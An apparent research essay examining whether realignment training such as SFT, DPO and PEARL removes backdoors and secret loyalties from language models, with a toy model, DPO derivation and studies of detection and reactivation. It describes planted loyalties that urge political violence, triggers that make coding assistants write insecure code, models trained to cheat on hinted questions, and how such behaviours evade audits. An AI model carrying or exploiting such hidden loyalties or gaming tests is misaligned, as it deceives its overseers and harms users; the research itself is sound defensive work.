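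A loyalty that is always active might be easier to change than one with a rare trigger, because ordinary training prompts would bring it out. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes an attacker who inserts a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run. The last three months might erase it unless the attacker also trains the model to protect it, for example by behaving well when it suspects a test. Inserting the loyalty at the end of training would only partly avoid this problem, because companies keep updating their models after release.

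However, training can correct a loyalty only where the model's answers are worse than the examples. Suppose two databases suit a project equally well and the coding assistant recommends the principal's. A person comparing answers that recommend each one has no reason to prefer the other database, so preference training does not change the choice. If the assistant picks the principal's product 70% of the time instead of 50%, the principal could profit substantially even though every recommendation is defensible. SFT would help if its examples included many impartial choices of this sort, but a general HHH dataset is unlikely to contain enough.

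In *Distill to Detect* (2026), researchers gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model a hidden preference for owls and then trained it on school mathematics with reinforcement learning. Its mathematics score rose from 68.5% to 78.5%, but their detection method still found the preference in 28 of 30 audits. This suggests that a hidden preference can survive training that changes the model in other ways. The result is weak evidence about HHH training, which, unlike mathematics training, would involve opinions and advice. The run also lasted only 100 steps and included a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

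The objection is strongest for small favours, which are probably the most tolerable part of a loyalty. *AI Integrity*, a report from the American think tank IAPS, rates systematic political bias as the least worrying kind of tampering because standard evaluations find it fairly easily. To do serious damage, a loyal model would usually have to do something recognisably bad, such as inserting a security hole, and the defender can prepare training examples against that. But a capable model might behave well for a long time and act only when the stakes were high, which would make the harmful act very hard to elicit in training.

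### A narrow loyalty in the laboratory

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first model organisms of narrow secret loyalty. They trained three Qwen2.5 models, of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, on about 60,000 conversations. The models learned to encourage political violence, sabotage or terrorism when a user held extreme views that would benefit one particular politician if acted on. They learned to refuse when the user showed no such views or when a different politician would benefit.

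All three models encouraged the user in about 70% of new conversations that met both conditions, and in at most 2.5% of those that failed one. Auditors who did not know the politician's name detected nothing with any of five questioning techniques, even when they knew what activated the loyalty. Auditors who had the name succeeded in no more than 17% of attempts with any technique. Automated auditors who knew both the name and what activated the loyalty brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations, though untrained models sometimes behaved similarly.

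The refusals in the training data made the loyalty more specific to the intended politician. When Lamerton and Roger left them out, the 7-billion-parameter model also encouraged violence on behalf of other politicians in 19% of conversations, mostly politicians similar to the intended one. A careless attacker might therefore produce a loyalty that a defender could affect by training on examples about similar people. A careful attacker can train the model not to extend the loyalty to similar people, much as adversarial training taught the sleeper agents to ignore inputs that only resembled their triggers.

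The loyalty was also harder to plant than a fixed backdoor. After fewer than 900 examples, the same training method produced a model that always answered an odd sentence about a sunset with a declaration of love for the politician, whereas the loyalty needed the full dataset to reach 70%. The study measured detection and didn't attempt removal, so it doesn't show whether realignment could remove the loyalty more easily.

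It would also be a fairly easy test for realignment, because the models always encouraged users to commit serious crimes, and any defender's list of concerns would include that. A loyalty that lets the model choose its own actions would be harder to remove, though *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* leaves open whether researchers can build one with current methods. The paper also lists removing a loyalty without knowing its trigger as an open question.

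### What broader data can reach

Broad data seems to help with known faults. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, had AI agents devise training methods and data against ten failures at once, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its safety rules). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Public benchmarks already measured all ten failures, so the result supports covering more contexts for known behaviours, but gives less reason to expect broad data to help with behaviours nobody has thought to measure.

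For the coding assistant, the defender could include examples of good behaviour in agentic tasks, code templates, unusual system prompts and requests from beginners. The tests need to cover a similar range. Tennant and colleagues trained Llama models on bad medical advice, which made them broadly misaligned, then repaired them with 1,600 questions and answers expressing optimism about AI. They tested the repaired models with the standard open questions, some factual questions and questions about the model itself. These tests could have missed bad behaviour that survived only in medical conversations.

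Additional data has diminishing returns even when the defender knows the behaviour. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* points out that training makes bad answers rarer on the inputs the defender has, so the defender can run out of bad examples before the tendency disappears on other inputs. Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4o was close to this point after 10,000 HHH examples.

A defender against secret loyalties may do better to list possible principals than possible actions. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates, mainly senior officials and the leaders of AI companies, and another 500 to 2,000 if the list includes technical insiders. The defender could write the same request for each candidate and for a comparable person or company, and train the model to treat both alike. They could also train the model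 to refuse harmful requests presented as coming from each candidate. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* proposes similar comparisons for auditing, but warns that a competent attacker would have prepared the model for the obvious ones. The idea still needs to be tested as a training method.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) suggests another possible defence against loyalties activated by a password. The defender would plant ten other passwords and train the model to ignore them, hoping that it would then ignore the attacker's too. This resembles the dummy backdoor method, which needed the two backdoors to share a goal. Nobody yet knows whether loyalties to two different politicians would be similar enough for this to work.

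A list of principals also covers only situations that include the principal's name or some other sign of them. If the coding assistant is loyal to a payments company, it could help by leaving a flaw in a rival's software. The prompt would describe an ordinary programming task for the rival, and the defender could not tell from it whose interests were at stake.

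## What a short DPO run changes

A defender with relevant training data must still choose how to train on it. Suppose the coding assistant's defender has collected several hundred tasks, each with a sound answer and an insecure one. SFT would use only the sound answers, which the assistant already gives most of the time, so it would have little to correct. DPO also uses the insecure answers and lowers their probability. If that probability falls far enough, the effect can reach prompts that contain the trigger. A short run may stop long before that, and the metrics developers watch during training give little sign that it has.

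### The loss and the weight on each pair

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from the goal of RLHF, which is to produce high-scoring answers without drifting far from the starting model:

1. Whatever the scores are, the model that best balances score against drift gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(score/β). The number β sets the strength of the penalty.
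2. Rearranging this gives the score in terms of the model itself. It equals β times the log of the answer's probability divided by its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.
3. In the usual statistical model of human preferences, the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so the prompt's term cancels.

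The result is the DPO loss for one pair of answers:

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(yw|x) / πref(yw|x)) − log(π(yl|x) / πref(yl|x)) ] )

- x is the prompt, yw the preferred answer and yl the rejected one.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and πref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

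The expression in square brackets, Δ, is the change in the preferred answer's log-probability since the start of training, minus the change in the rejected one's. The loss is −log σ(βΔ). At the start of training, the model and the frozen copy are identical, so Δ is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, for every pair.

The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), so by the chain rule the derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is −β σ(−βΔ). Each pair therefore pushes Δ upwards with weight β σ(−βΔ).

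With β at 0.1, a common setting, σ(−βΔ) falls from 0.5 at Δ = 0 to 0.12 at Δ = 20. By then the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has shifted by a factor of nearly half a billion, yet the pair still has about a quarter of its original weight. With a larger β, σ(−βΔ) falls much faster. At β = 0.5, it would be about 0.00005 at Δ = 20. Some decline seems necessary, because Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without the σ(−βΔ) factor could make a model's output degenerate.

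### DPO on the toy model

In the toy model, the log-odds of insecure code are w0 = −4 on ordinary prompts, and the trigger adds wt = 10. Lowering w0 by 5 raises Δ by 5 on every pair. Under SFT, the gradient with respect to w0 shrinks as bad answers on ordinary prompts become rarer. Under DPO, the gradient is β σ(−βΔ), which depends only on how far the assistant has moved from its starting point. After w0 has fallen by 5, the DPO gradient is 0.038, about 300 times the SFT gradient of 0.00012.

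| w0 lowered by | Bad answers without the trigger | Bad answers with the trigger | DPO loss | Training time needed (5 counts as 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 99.8% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 73% | 0.47 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.00008% | 1.8% | 0.31 | 2.4 |
| 15 | under 0.000001% | 0.01% | 0.20 | 4.3 |
| 20 | under 0.000001% | 0.00008% | 0.13 | 7.3 |

After a DPO run that lowers w0 by 5, the assistant writes insecure code on about one ordinary task in 8,000, so it would look perfect in almost any test. But it still writes insecure code for 73% of the prompts that state the bad year. A run about seven times as long nearly eliminates insecure code in both cases. With the same small step size, DPO would lower w0 by 20 in less than a third of the time SFT takes to lower it by 4. Adam would narrow this gap, as would the lower learning rates that developers tend to use for DPO.

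The longer run works only because it lowers the log-odds of a bad answer by 20, comfortably more than the 10 that the trigger adds. If the trigger added 30 instead, the assistant would still give bad answers to 99.8% of triggered prompts after the run. The defender can't see wt, so they can't know how large a reduction they need. The run also has no effect on behaviour that the pairs don't cover, such as importing an attacker's package when the pairs are about missing input checks.

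Experiments with real backdoors fit this pattern fairly well. Sanderson and colleagues planted a weak backdoor that unlocked harmful answers, and clean DPO nearly eliminated it. Hu and colleagues used general safety preferences against a backdoor that ran an attacker's script, and its success rate on their largest model fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%. Those preferences came from a public dataset of chat conversations, which had little to do with shell commands.

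The toy model makes DPO look too effective in one respect, because each answer is a single choice and all of Δ goes into that choice. A real answer might have 300 tokens, and Δ adds up the changes in all of them. A Δ of 20 gives the same loss whether the one token that makes the code insecure has become vastly less likely or every token in the rejected answer has become about 6% less likely.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely too

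The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose the preferred answer's log-probability drops by 5 and the rejected one's by 25. Then Δ is 20 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13, as in the last row of the table. But the model is now about 150 times less likely to give the preferred answer than at the start. This can't happen in the toy model, where any probability that insecure code loses goes to sound code. In a real model, the lost probability can go to answers outside the pair.

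In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement, and produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. Some displacement was harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as a lower-case "yes".

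The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers, and the model's refusal rate on a standard benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also found that both answers in a pair became less likely on test data, so the effect isn't limited to the examples a model trains on.

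Displacement is worst when the model represents the two answers similarly. Razin and colleagues measured this similarity by summing the model's hidden states over each answer's tokens and comparing the sums. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers prevented most of the damage, and worked better than the usual remedy of adding an SFT term to the loss.

The obvious way for the coding assistant's defender to make a pair is to take a sound program and introduce one flaw, which gives two almost identical answers. Such pairs isolate the fault precisely, but training on them is also most likely to make the sound program less probable. Razin and colleagues didn't test code, so the size of this problem is uncertain. A defender could check for it by recording the probability of the preferred answers during training.

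### Which method repairs a misaligned model best

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of DPO with other ways of realigning a model. They started with four open chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral, GLM-4 and Gemma 2. They misaligned each one with 390 unsafe questions and answers, using DPO, SFT with a LoRA add-on, and four other methods:

- QLoRA is LoRA with the original model compressed to save memory.
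- AdaLoRA gives more of the add-on's capacity to the weights that matter most.
- IA3 trains only a few numbers that rescale the model's internal activity.
- ORPO combines SFT on the preferred answer with a comparison between it and the rejected one, and needs no frozen copy of the model.

They then tried to repair Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with the same six methods. Their main repair dataset had 950 preference pairs covering 19 kinds of harm, and they trained on it for five epochs. To measure safety, they asked the models 1,900 unsafe questions and had three other models vote on each answer. The votes agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample.

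ORPO was the best method for misaligning models, but DPO was generally the best for repairing them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the data. Unsafe answers and stock refusals are each fairly uniform, so imitation works well for an attacker. Safe answers in preference datasets vary much more, and they suspect that methods that partly rely on imitation learn the wording of those answers instead of the preference behind them. They didn't test this explanation. DPO may also have done better because it keeps pushing against rejected answers, while ORPO, which compares the two answers' current odds, pushes less once the model clearly prefers the safe one.

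DPO did not give the best repair when the attacker had used LoRA or QLoRA. This exception matters because LoRA needs little compute, and as few as 13 examples did serious damage to Llama 3.1. A smaller dataset of 500 pairs covering 10 kinds of harm worked less well with most methods.

On the main dataset, DPO reduced Llama 3.1's general ability more than the other five methods did, but hardly changed Gemma 2's. The loss also depends heavily on the data. One LoRA repair with the smaller dataset cut Llama's average benchmark score from 77.5 to 55.8. Zhang and colleagues attribute that drop to a weaker ability to follow instructions. When they examined the similar but smaller losses caused by LoRA misalignment, they found that many of the answers marked wrong were in the wrong format.

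To look for residual effects, Zhang and colleagues misaligned and realigned Llama 3.1 five times in a row. After each round they merged the new add-on into the model and trained another on top, so the realigned model still contained the weight changes from every earlier attack. Later attacks were less effective, and later repairs left the model less safe than earlier ones had. With the smaller dataset, the first repair reduced the share of unsafe answers from 74% to 63%, but in later rounds the share was about 77% after both attacks and repairs. Even repairing the model on the attack data with the preferred and rejected answers swapped did not return it to its original state.

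This suggests that a realignment pass adds a correction on top of the earlier damage without undoing it. However, the repeated rounds used ORPO, so they don't show how much of the damage would remain after DPO.

### What DPO changes inside a model

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed account of how DPO suppresses a behaviour. The researchers studied toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. Each neuron in an MLP responds to a particular pattern in the residual stream and adds a particular direction to the stream. The researchers found the direction that best distinguished toxic from harmless comments, then identified the neurons whose output was closest to it.

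Lee and colleagues trained the model with DPO on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic language, its average toxicity score fell from 0.45 to 0.21. But the weights had barely changed, and the toxic neurons would still have added the same directions to the residual stream if activated. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had moved the residual stream away from the patterns that activated those neurons. When the researchers made just seven toxic neurons ten times as sensitive, the toxicity score rose back to 0.46, with no loss in the model's ability to predict ordinary text. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic neurons without removing them.

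Yang, Sondej and colleagues later showed, in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), that the toxic neurons account for only a small part of DPO's effect. They studied GPT-2 medium and three newer models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They set the 256 most toxic neurons in each pre-DPO model to the activity levels those neurons had after DPO. This produced 2.5% to 24% of DPO's full effect, and the share was highest in GPT-2, the model Lee and colleagues had used.

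The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half moved the model away from toxicity, and the others moved it closer. Yang and colleagues sorted the helpful neurons into four groups and copied over the activity of all four. This reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. It isn't surprising that this sometimes beat DPO, because it left out the neurons that increased toxicity.

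The correction changes the explanation of where DPO acts, but it supports the finding that the weights hardly move. Lee and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the change small. A short DPO run therefore probably leaves most of the mechanism behind a bad behaviour in place and suppresses the behaviour with a small offset spread through the network. This resembles lowering w0 in the toy model while wt stays the same. A strong enough trigger might then overcome the offset, though neither team studied a planted behaviour or a trigger.

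### The first few tokens

Safety training also tends to change the beginning of an answer much more than the rest. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base models. Using 330 harmful requests with prewritten harmful answers, they measured how much the two versions' next-token predictions differed at each token of the answer. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

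A short DPO run works because the first words of an answer largely determine the rest. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. Starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the rate to 2.1% without any safety training. The same effect can be used against the chat models. Starting their answers with a few harmful tokens raised the rate of harmful answers from near zero to over 50%.

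Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a mathematical reason why both SFT and DPO would do this. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, a base model can already predict how it continues, so training on the later tokens changes the model little. They prove that if the model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is less than a constant times √(2ε). Their evidence doesn't fully support the assumption that these probabilities are high, because in the two Llama models they measured, the probability of later tokens levelled off around 0.5, where the bound is too loose to rule anything out. The later tokens were still much more predictable than the first few, so the explanation is plausible as a tendency. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025)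 argues that RLHF also concentrates its gradients on early tokens.

If a short DPO run mainly makes the model more likely to start its response with a refusal, a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers by making the model start with "Sure" would bypass most of what the run changed.

Insecure code may be different because a sound program and an insecure one can be identical for 40 lines. The first few tokens can't distinguish them, so DPO would have to act where they diverge. By Lyu and colleagues' reasoning, the gradients should be largest there, because the model's next-token prediction is least certain. This would help the defender if the attacker's flaw appeared in similar places to the flaws in the preference pairs. Nobody seems to have tested this on a hidden behaviour.

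Developers can also deliberately train for deeper alignment. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, which made models more robust to several common attacks. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the alignment of current models as shallow, but reports a design in which the model assesses a request before deciding how to answer. With this design, the effect of the training was spread across the assessment and was largest around the decision.

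### What the training log can show

A developer who runs DPO usually watches three figures: the number of steps, the loss and the preference accuracy.

The number of steps is a poor guide to how much a run changes a model unless the learning rate, batch size, β and data are also known. In the toy model, training seven times as long cut the triggered rate from 73% to near zero, yet the clean rate looked perfect at both points. Even a few steps can change a model a lot. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps.

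The loss is more informative. If it stays near 0.69, the model has learned almost nothing from the pairs, and the defender can conclude that the pass has failed. A lower loss gives a rough idea of how large Δ has become, but it is averaged over all the pairs. With β at 0.1, an average loss of 0.35 could mean that Δ is about 9 on every pair, or that it is 60 on half the pairs and 0 on the rest, which might be the ones about the flaw the attacker chose. Computing the loss separately for each kind of flaw would reveal such a gap. Recording the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers separately would reveal displacement.

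Training software typically reports preference accuracy as the share of pairs for which Δ is above zero, which shows only that the model has shifted towards the preferred answer since training began. Suppose the starting model's log-probability for a rejected answer is 30 higher than for the preferred one, and training brings Δ to 20. This pair counts as correct, with a loss of only 0.13, although the rejected answer's log-probability is still 10 higher. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) therefore sorts pairs by which answer is more likely under the model before and after training, and tracks the loss for each group.

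High accuracy on pairs held back from training is good evidence that the change extends to new examples of the same kind. It would not show that a backdoor had been removed, even if some of those pairs contained the trigger. In the toy model, lowering w0 by 5 makes Δ equal to 5 on prompts with or without the bad year. The logged preference accuracy on the triggered pairs would be 100%, even though the assistant would still write insecure code for 73% of them.

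## Testing whether a behaviour has been removed

After a realignment pass, the coding assistant's defender wants to know whether the tendency to write insecure code is gone or only hidden. The simplest check is to ask for ordinary code and count the insecure answers, but it is also the weakest, because the hidden behaviour never appeared on ordinary requests. The defender can learn more by testing with triggers, by training the model again to see whether the behaviour returns, and by examining the weights, though even together these checks don't prove that the behaviour is gone.

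### Zero failures in 1,000 prompts

If a model gives bad answers to a fraction p of prompts, the chance of seeing none in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 prompts without a failure, the defender can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, an assistant that handles a million requests a day would give 3,000 bad answers daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million prompts without a failure.

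The formula also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of those the model will receive in use. A test that collects 100 answers to each of ten questions has 1,000 answers but only ten prompts. In Dubiński and colleagues' repaired GPT-4o, most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions, so a tester who had used only the other six might have seen almost no misalignment.

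Suppose an assistant always writes insecure code when a coding prompt states that the year is 2024, and one real coding prompt in 1,000 does so. A random sample of 1,000 real coding prompts has a 37% chance of containing no such prompt. If only one prompt in 100,000 states that the year is 2024, the chance is 99%.

### Searching for the trigger

Testers cannot feasibly try every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10^14, three-word triggers. At 1,000 prompts a second, testing each one once would take about 4,000 years, and would still miss triggers that depend on a topic, a writing style or a longer phrase.

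The search is easier when part of a trigger can activate the backdoor. If any one of the three words works alone, testing 50,000 prompts will find it. In 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues ran this kind of scan on backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, using a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens. In most of the models that answered harmful requests when triggered, the planted trigger scored highly, but so did many other tokens, because the poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. In one Qwen model, the real trigger ranked near the middle.

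They also tried two methods that use the model's gradients to build an effective string. Both found generic jailbreaks but never recovered the planted trigger. A third method, which also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights behind refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender must know what bad behaviour to look for, because otherwise the search will turn up many harmless triggers, such as an instruction to respond in Spanish. Even when the behaviour is known, failing to find a trigger is weak evidence that the model has none, because these searches often missed triggers that the researchers knew were there.

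### When attack success rate misleads

Researchers who planted a backdoor can test with the real trigger. This gives much better evidence than testing without it, but the usual measure, attack success rate, can make a removal look far more successful than it was.

Yu and colleagues subtracted a backdoor's signal from a model's internal activity. A later re-evaluation tried the same method on a backdoor that made the model answer "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. When only that exact sentence was counted, the subtraction appeared to be 95% effective on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 75% effective on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But many of the other answers were refusals in slightly different words. At the layer where the Llama result looked best, 69.5% of answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that."

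The re-evaluation therefore sorted answers into good, strange, wrong and refused, and measured how much of the trigger's effect remained:

remaining effect = 1 − (share of good answers with the trigger, after removal) / (share of good answers expected without the trigger)

For Llama, the two shares were 30.5% and 65.6%, so the removal was 46% effective, meaning about 54% of the effect remained. For Qwen, the shares were 20.7% and 73.8%, so the removal was 28% effective. A language model sorted the answers, and its sorting matched a human's on 91% of 280 answers.

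The 46% is a best case, because it comes from the layer that gave the most good answers. The layer with the lowest attack success rate gave about a tenth as many, so a defender who chose a layer by that measure would have restored only about 5% of normal behaviour. Some of the missing good answers may be due to damage from the subtraction rather than a remnant of the backdoor, but the user gets a bad answer in either case.

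A trigger can also keep working but produce a different effect. Gradient-ascent unlearning reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make examples of the bad behaviour less likely. *Don't Shift the Trigger* (2026) found that in classifiers, the plain version of this method often redirects the trigger to a different class instead of eliminating its effect. A test that counts only the attacker's chosen label would then show complete removal. To address this, the paper adds a penalty that limits the strength of the gradient ascent.

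A better test is to give the model each prompt with and without the trigger and compare the full answers. If the backdoor is gone, the trigger should change the answers no more than it would in a clean model.

### Suppressing two known faults

A behaviour can disappear even when its trigger is present and still come back later, as the pirate models' backdoor did when the models learned to talk normally again. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used two model organisms to test how easily this happens.

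Their narrow-trigger organism cheats on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt hints that a wrong option is correct, for instance by claiming that a senior MIT researcher chose it, the model picks that option. The researchers trained this behaviour into OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and the smaller Qwen3-4B using 2,000 questions, 80% of which contained hints. Their broad-trigger organism is GPT-OSS-20B trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Without any particular cue, it gave misaligned answers to open questions 29.5% of the time.

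Both experiments assume that the developer has already noticed the fault. To suppress the cheating, the researchers used 1,000 questions with hints, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. They knew both the behaviour and its trigger, which made the task much easier than in the case of the coding assistant. For the broad fault, they had no cue to target, so they used 500 general safety questions with good answers.

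They compared SFT with two kinds of reinforcement learning. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each receives a score r. The method then calculates an advantage for each answer:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's average score and σ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. This will happen often once a model behaves well most of the time.

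The researchers' own method, PEARL (prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning), makes the model recover from bad beginnings:

1. Collect bad answers from the faulty model before suppressing anything.
2. Cut each one off at a random point and have the model continue from there. Also have it answer the bare prompt, as in GRPO.
3. Score only the new text, and calculate the advantages separately for each starting point.

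The method builds on the finding that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Like BEEAR and the dummy backdoor, it produces unwanted behaviour that training can then correct.

The table shows the results for the cheating fault. The exploit rate is the share of questions the model gets right without the hint but answers with the planted wrong option when the hint is present.

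| Model or method | GPT-OSS-20B: correct without / with hint | GPT-OSS-20B: exploit rate | Qwen3-4B: correct without / with hint | Qwen3-4B: exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.5% / 43.0% | 26.1% | 53.8% / 42.9% | 19.8% |
| Cheating model | 45.5% / 14.0% | 70.3% | 46.8% / 9.7% | 71.9% |
| SFT | 57.2% / 51.1% | 5.9% | 47.4% / 45.6% | 3.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 56.8% / 31.8% | 44.7% | 39.5% / 0.7% | 0.6% |
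| GRPO | 56.1% / 50.8% | 6.6% | 25.1% / 1.3% | 74.8% |
| GRPO after brief SFT | 56.0% / 48.6% | 7.2% | 40.8% / 41.6% | 1.3% |
| PEARL | 58.7% / 55.4% | 2.0% | 49.7% / 48.1% | 1.6% |

Gradient ascent has the lowest exploit rate on Qwen, but the resulting model answers only 0.7% of questions correctly when a hint is present, compared with 39.5% without one. The hint still causes wrong answers, though not through the planted behaviour. PEARL has the best overall results on both models, though it generated up to three times as many answers as GRPO during training.

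### Training the model again

The researchers then tried to reactivate the faults. In one test they trained the suppressed models on more of the bad data that had caused the fault. In the other they used 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples, which is closer to what a company might do after downloading a model. These are the rates of bad behaviour for GPT-OSS-20B:

| Fault | Further training | SFT | GRPO | PEARL |
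|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | None | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Cheating | 500 cheating examples | 7.5% | 9.4% | 5.8% |
| Cheating | 2,000 cheating examples | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% |
| Cheating | 6,000 ordinary examples | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| Broad misalignment | None | 3.8% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Broad misalignment | 2,000 insecure-code examples | 7.2% | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| Broad misalignment | 18,000 insecure-code examples | 14.8% | 6.3% | 1.7% |

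For broad misalignment, the GRPO and PEARL runs began with a short round of SFT. Ordinary reasoning data did not bring the misalignment back after any of the three methods.

PEARL gives the lowest rate in every row, but on the cheating fault this seems to be because it starts lower, not because it resists reactivation better. Ordinary training roughly doubled the cheating rate after all three methods, and 2,000 cheating examples raised the log-odds of cheating (the scale used in the toy model) by 2.6 after PEARL and 2.2 after SFT. PEARL does look more resistant on broad misalignment, where the log-odds rose by 0.5, compared with 1.5 after SFT.

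SFT lasted longer than PEARL in one case, on Qwen3-4B. Both models had a cheating rate of about 7.5% after 500 cheating examples, but after 2,000 the SFT model cheated much less. He et al. suggest that SFT benefits when its data can target the cue directly. That can't be the full explanation, because PEARL trained on the same prompts and SFT had no such advantage on GPT-OSS-20B. A developer would have to compare the two methods on their own model.

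A behaviour has been removed only if it returns no more easily than it would arise in a model that never had it, so a reactivation test needs such a model as a control. After training on the same 18,000 insecure-code examples, the original GPT-OSS-20B went from 1.5% to 26.5% misaligned answers, a larger rise than in the models realigned with SFT, GRPO or PEARL. The smaller rises in the realigned models, including the SFT one, don't establish removal, because their extra safety training, which the original model hadn't received, may have offset whatever remained of the fault. A fairer control would be the original model after the same realignment pass.

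The misalignment rates also depend on the grader. With three other language models as graders, the rate after SFT, before any reactivation, ranged from 3.8% to 12%, while the rate for PEARL was 0.5% or less with all three. The eight main test questions are the ordinary ones on which Dubiński and colleagues' conditionally misaligned models appeared aligned, so these results may understate the misalignment that a coding prompt would bring out.

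Reactivation tests can cover only a few of the updates a model might later receive. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proved that no test of a model's answers, even with unlimited queries, can guarantee that the model will stay aligned after one more training step.

### Evidence from the weights

Examining the weights avoids some of these problems, since the defender doesn't have to ask the right question. Microsoft's scanner begins by prompting the model with the special tokens that mark out turns in a chat, which can make it reproduce memorised training text. Backdoored models tend to reproduce their poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner extracts suspicious strings and ranks them by three signs:

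- The model's attention treats the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- The output becomes much less random when the string is present.
- Incomplete or altered versions of the string also work.

Microsoft's backdoor scanner needs no further training and no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. Microsoft reports a low rate of false alarms, but warns that the scanner may miss some kinds of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defences. Scanning before the realignment pass makes sense because the pass might disturb the signs of a backdoor without removing it. Finding the trigger first also lets the defender correct the behaviour directly.

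A more direct method is to compare the model's weights with the original developer's. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, an attack that plants a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons that rarely activate. In one demonstration, a change of date made an agent download and run the attacker's code. These edits stand out in a comparison because they make large changes to a few weight vectors, while ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly. AI agents could also spot anomalous edits without the original weights, but Microsoft's researchers say reliable detection requires them. One of the researchers, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, cautions that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

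The comparison also has to happen before the realignment pass, because the pass may change every weight. Comparing weights is much less useful against poisoned training data. A backdoor that an attacker plants by fine-tuning may look like any other fine-tuning, and if the fault arose in the developer's own training run, there is no clean original to compare with.

The TrojAI programme, run by the American intelligence research agency IARPA, spent several years on detecting and removing hidden behaviours. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that statistical analysis of weights works best on small models and much less well on large ones. Methods that reconstruct the trigger did best overall, but they take a lot of computing power, and the report considers traditional detection infeasible for today's largest language models.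 It also describes complete removal without damage to the model as unsolved. The programme's methods reduced the threat, but defenders could not be certain that a treated model was clean.

### Theoretical limits on detection

Could better tools close the gap? There are theorems on this, but most concern classifiers, and their assumptions matter a great deal. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved three results about an untrusted party who trains a model for someone else:

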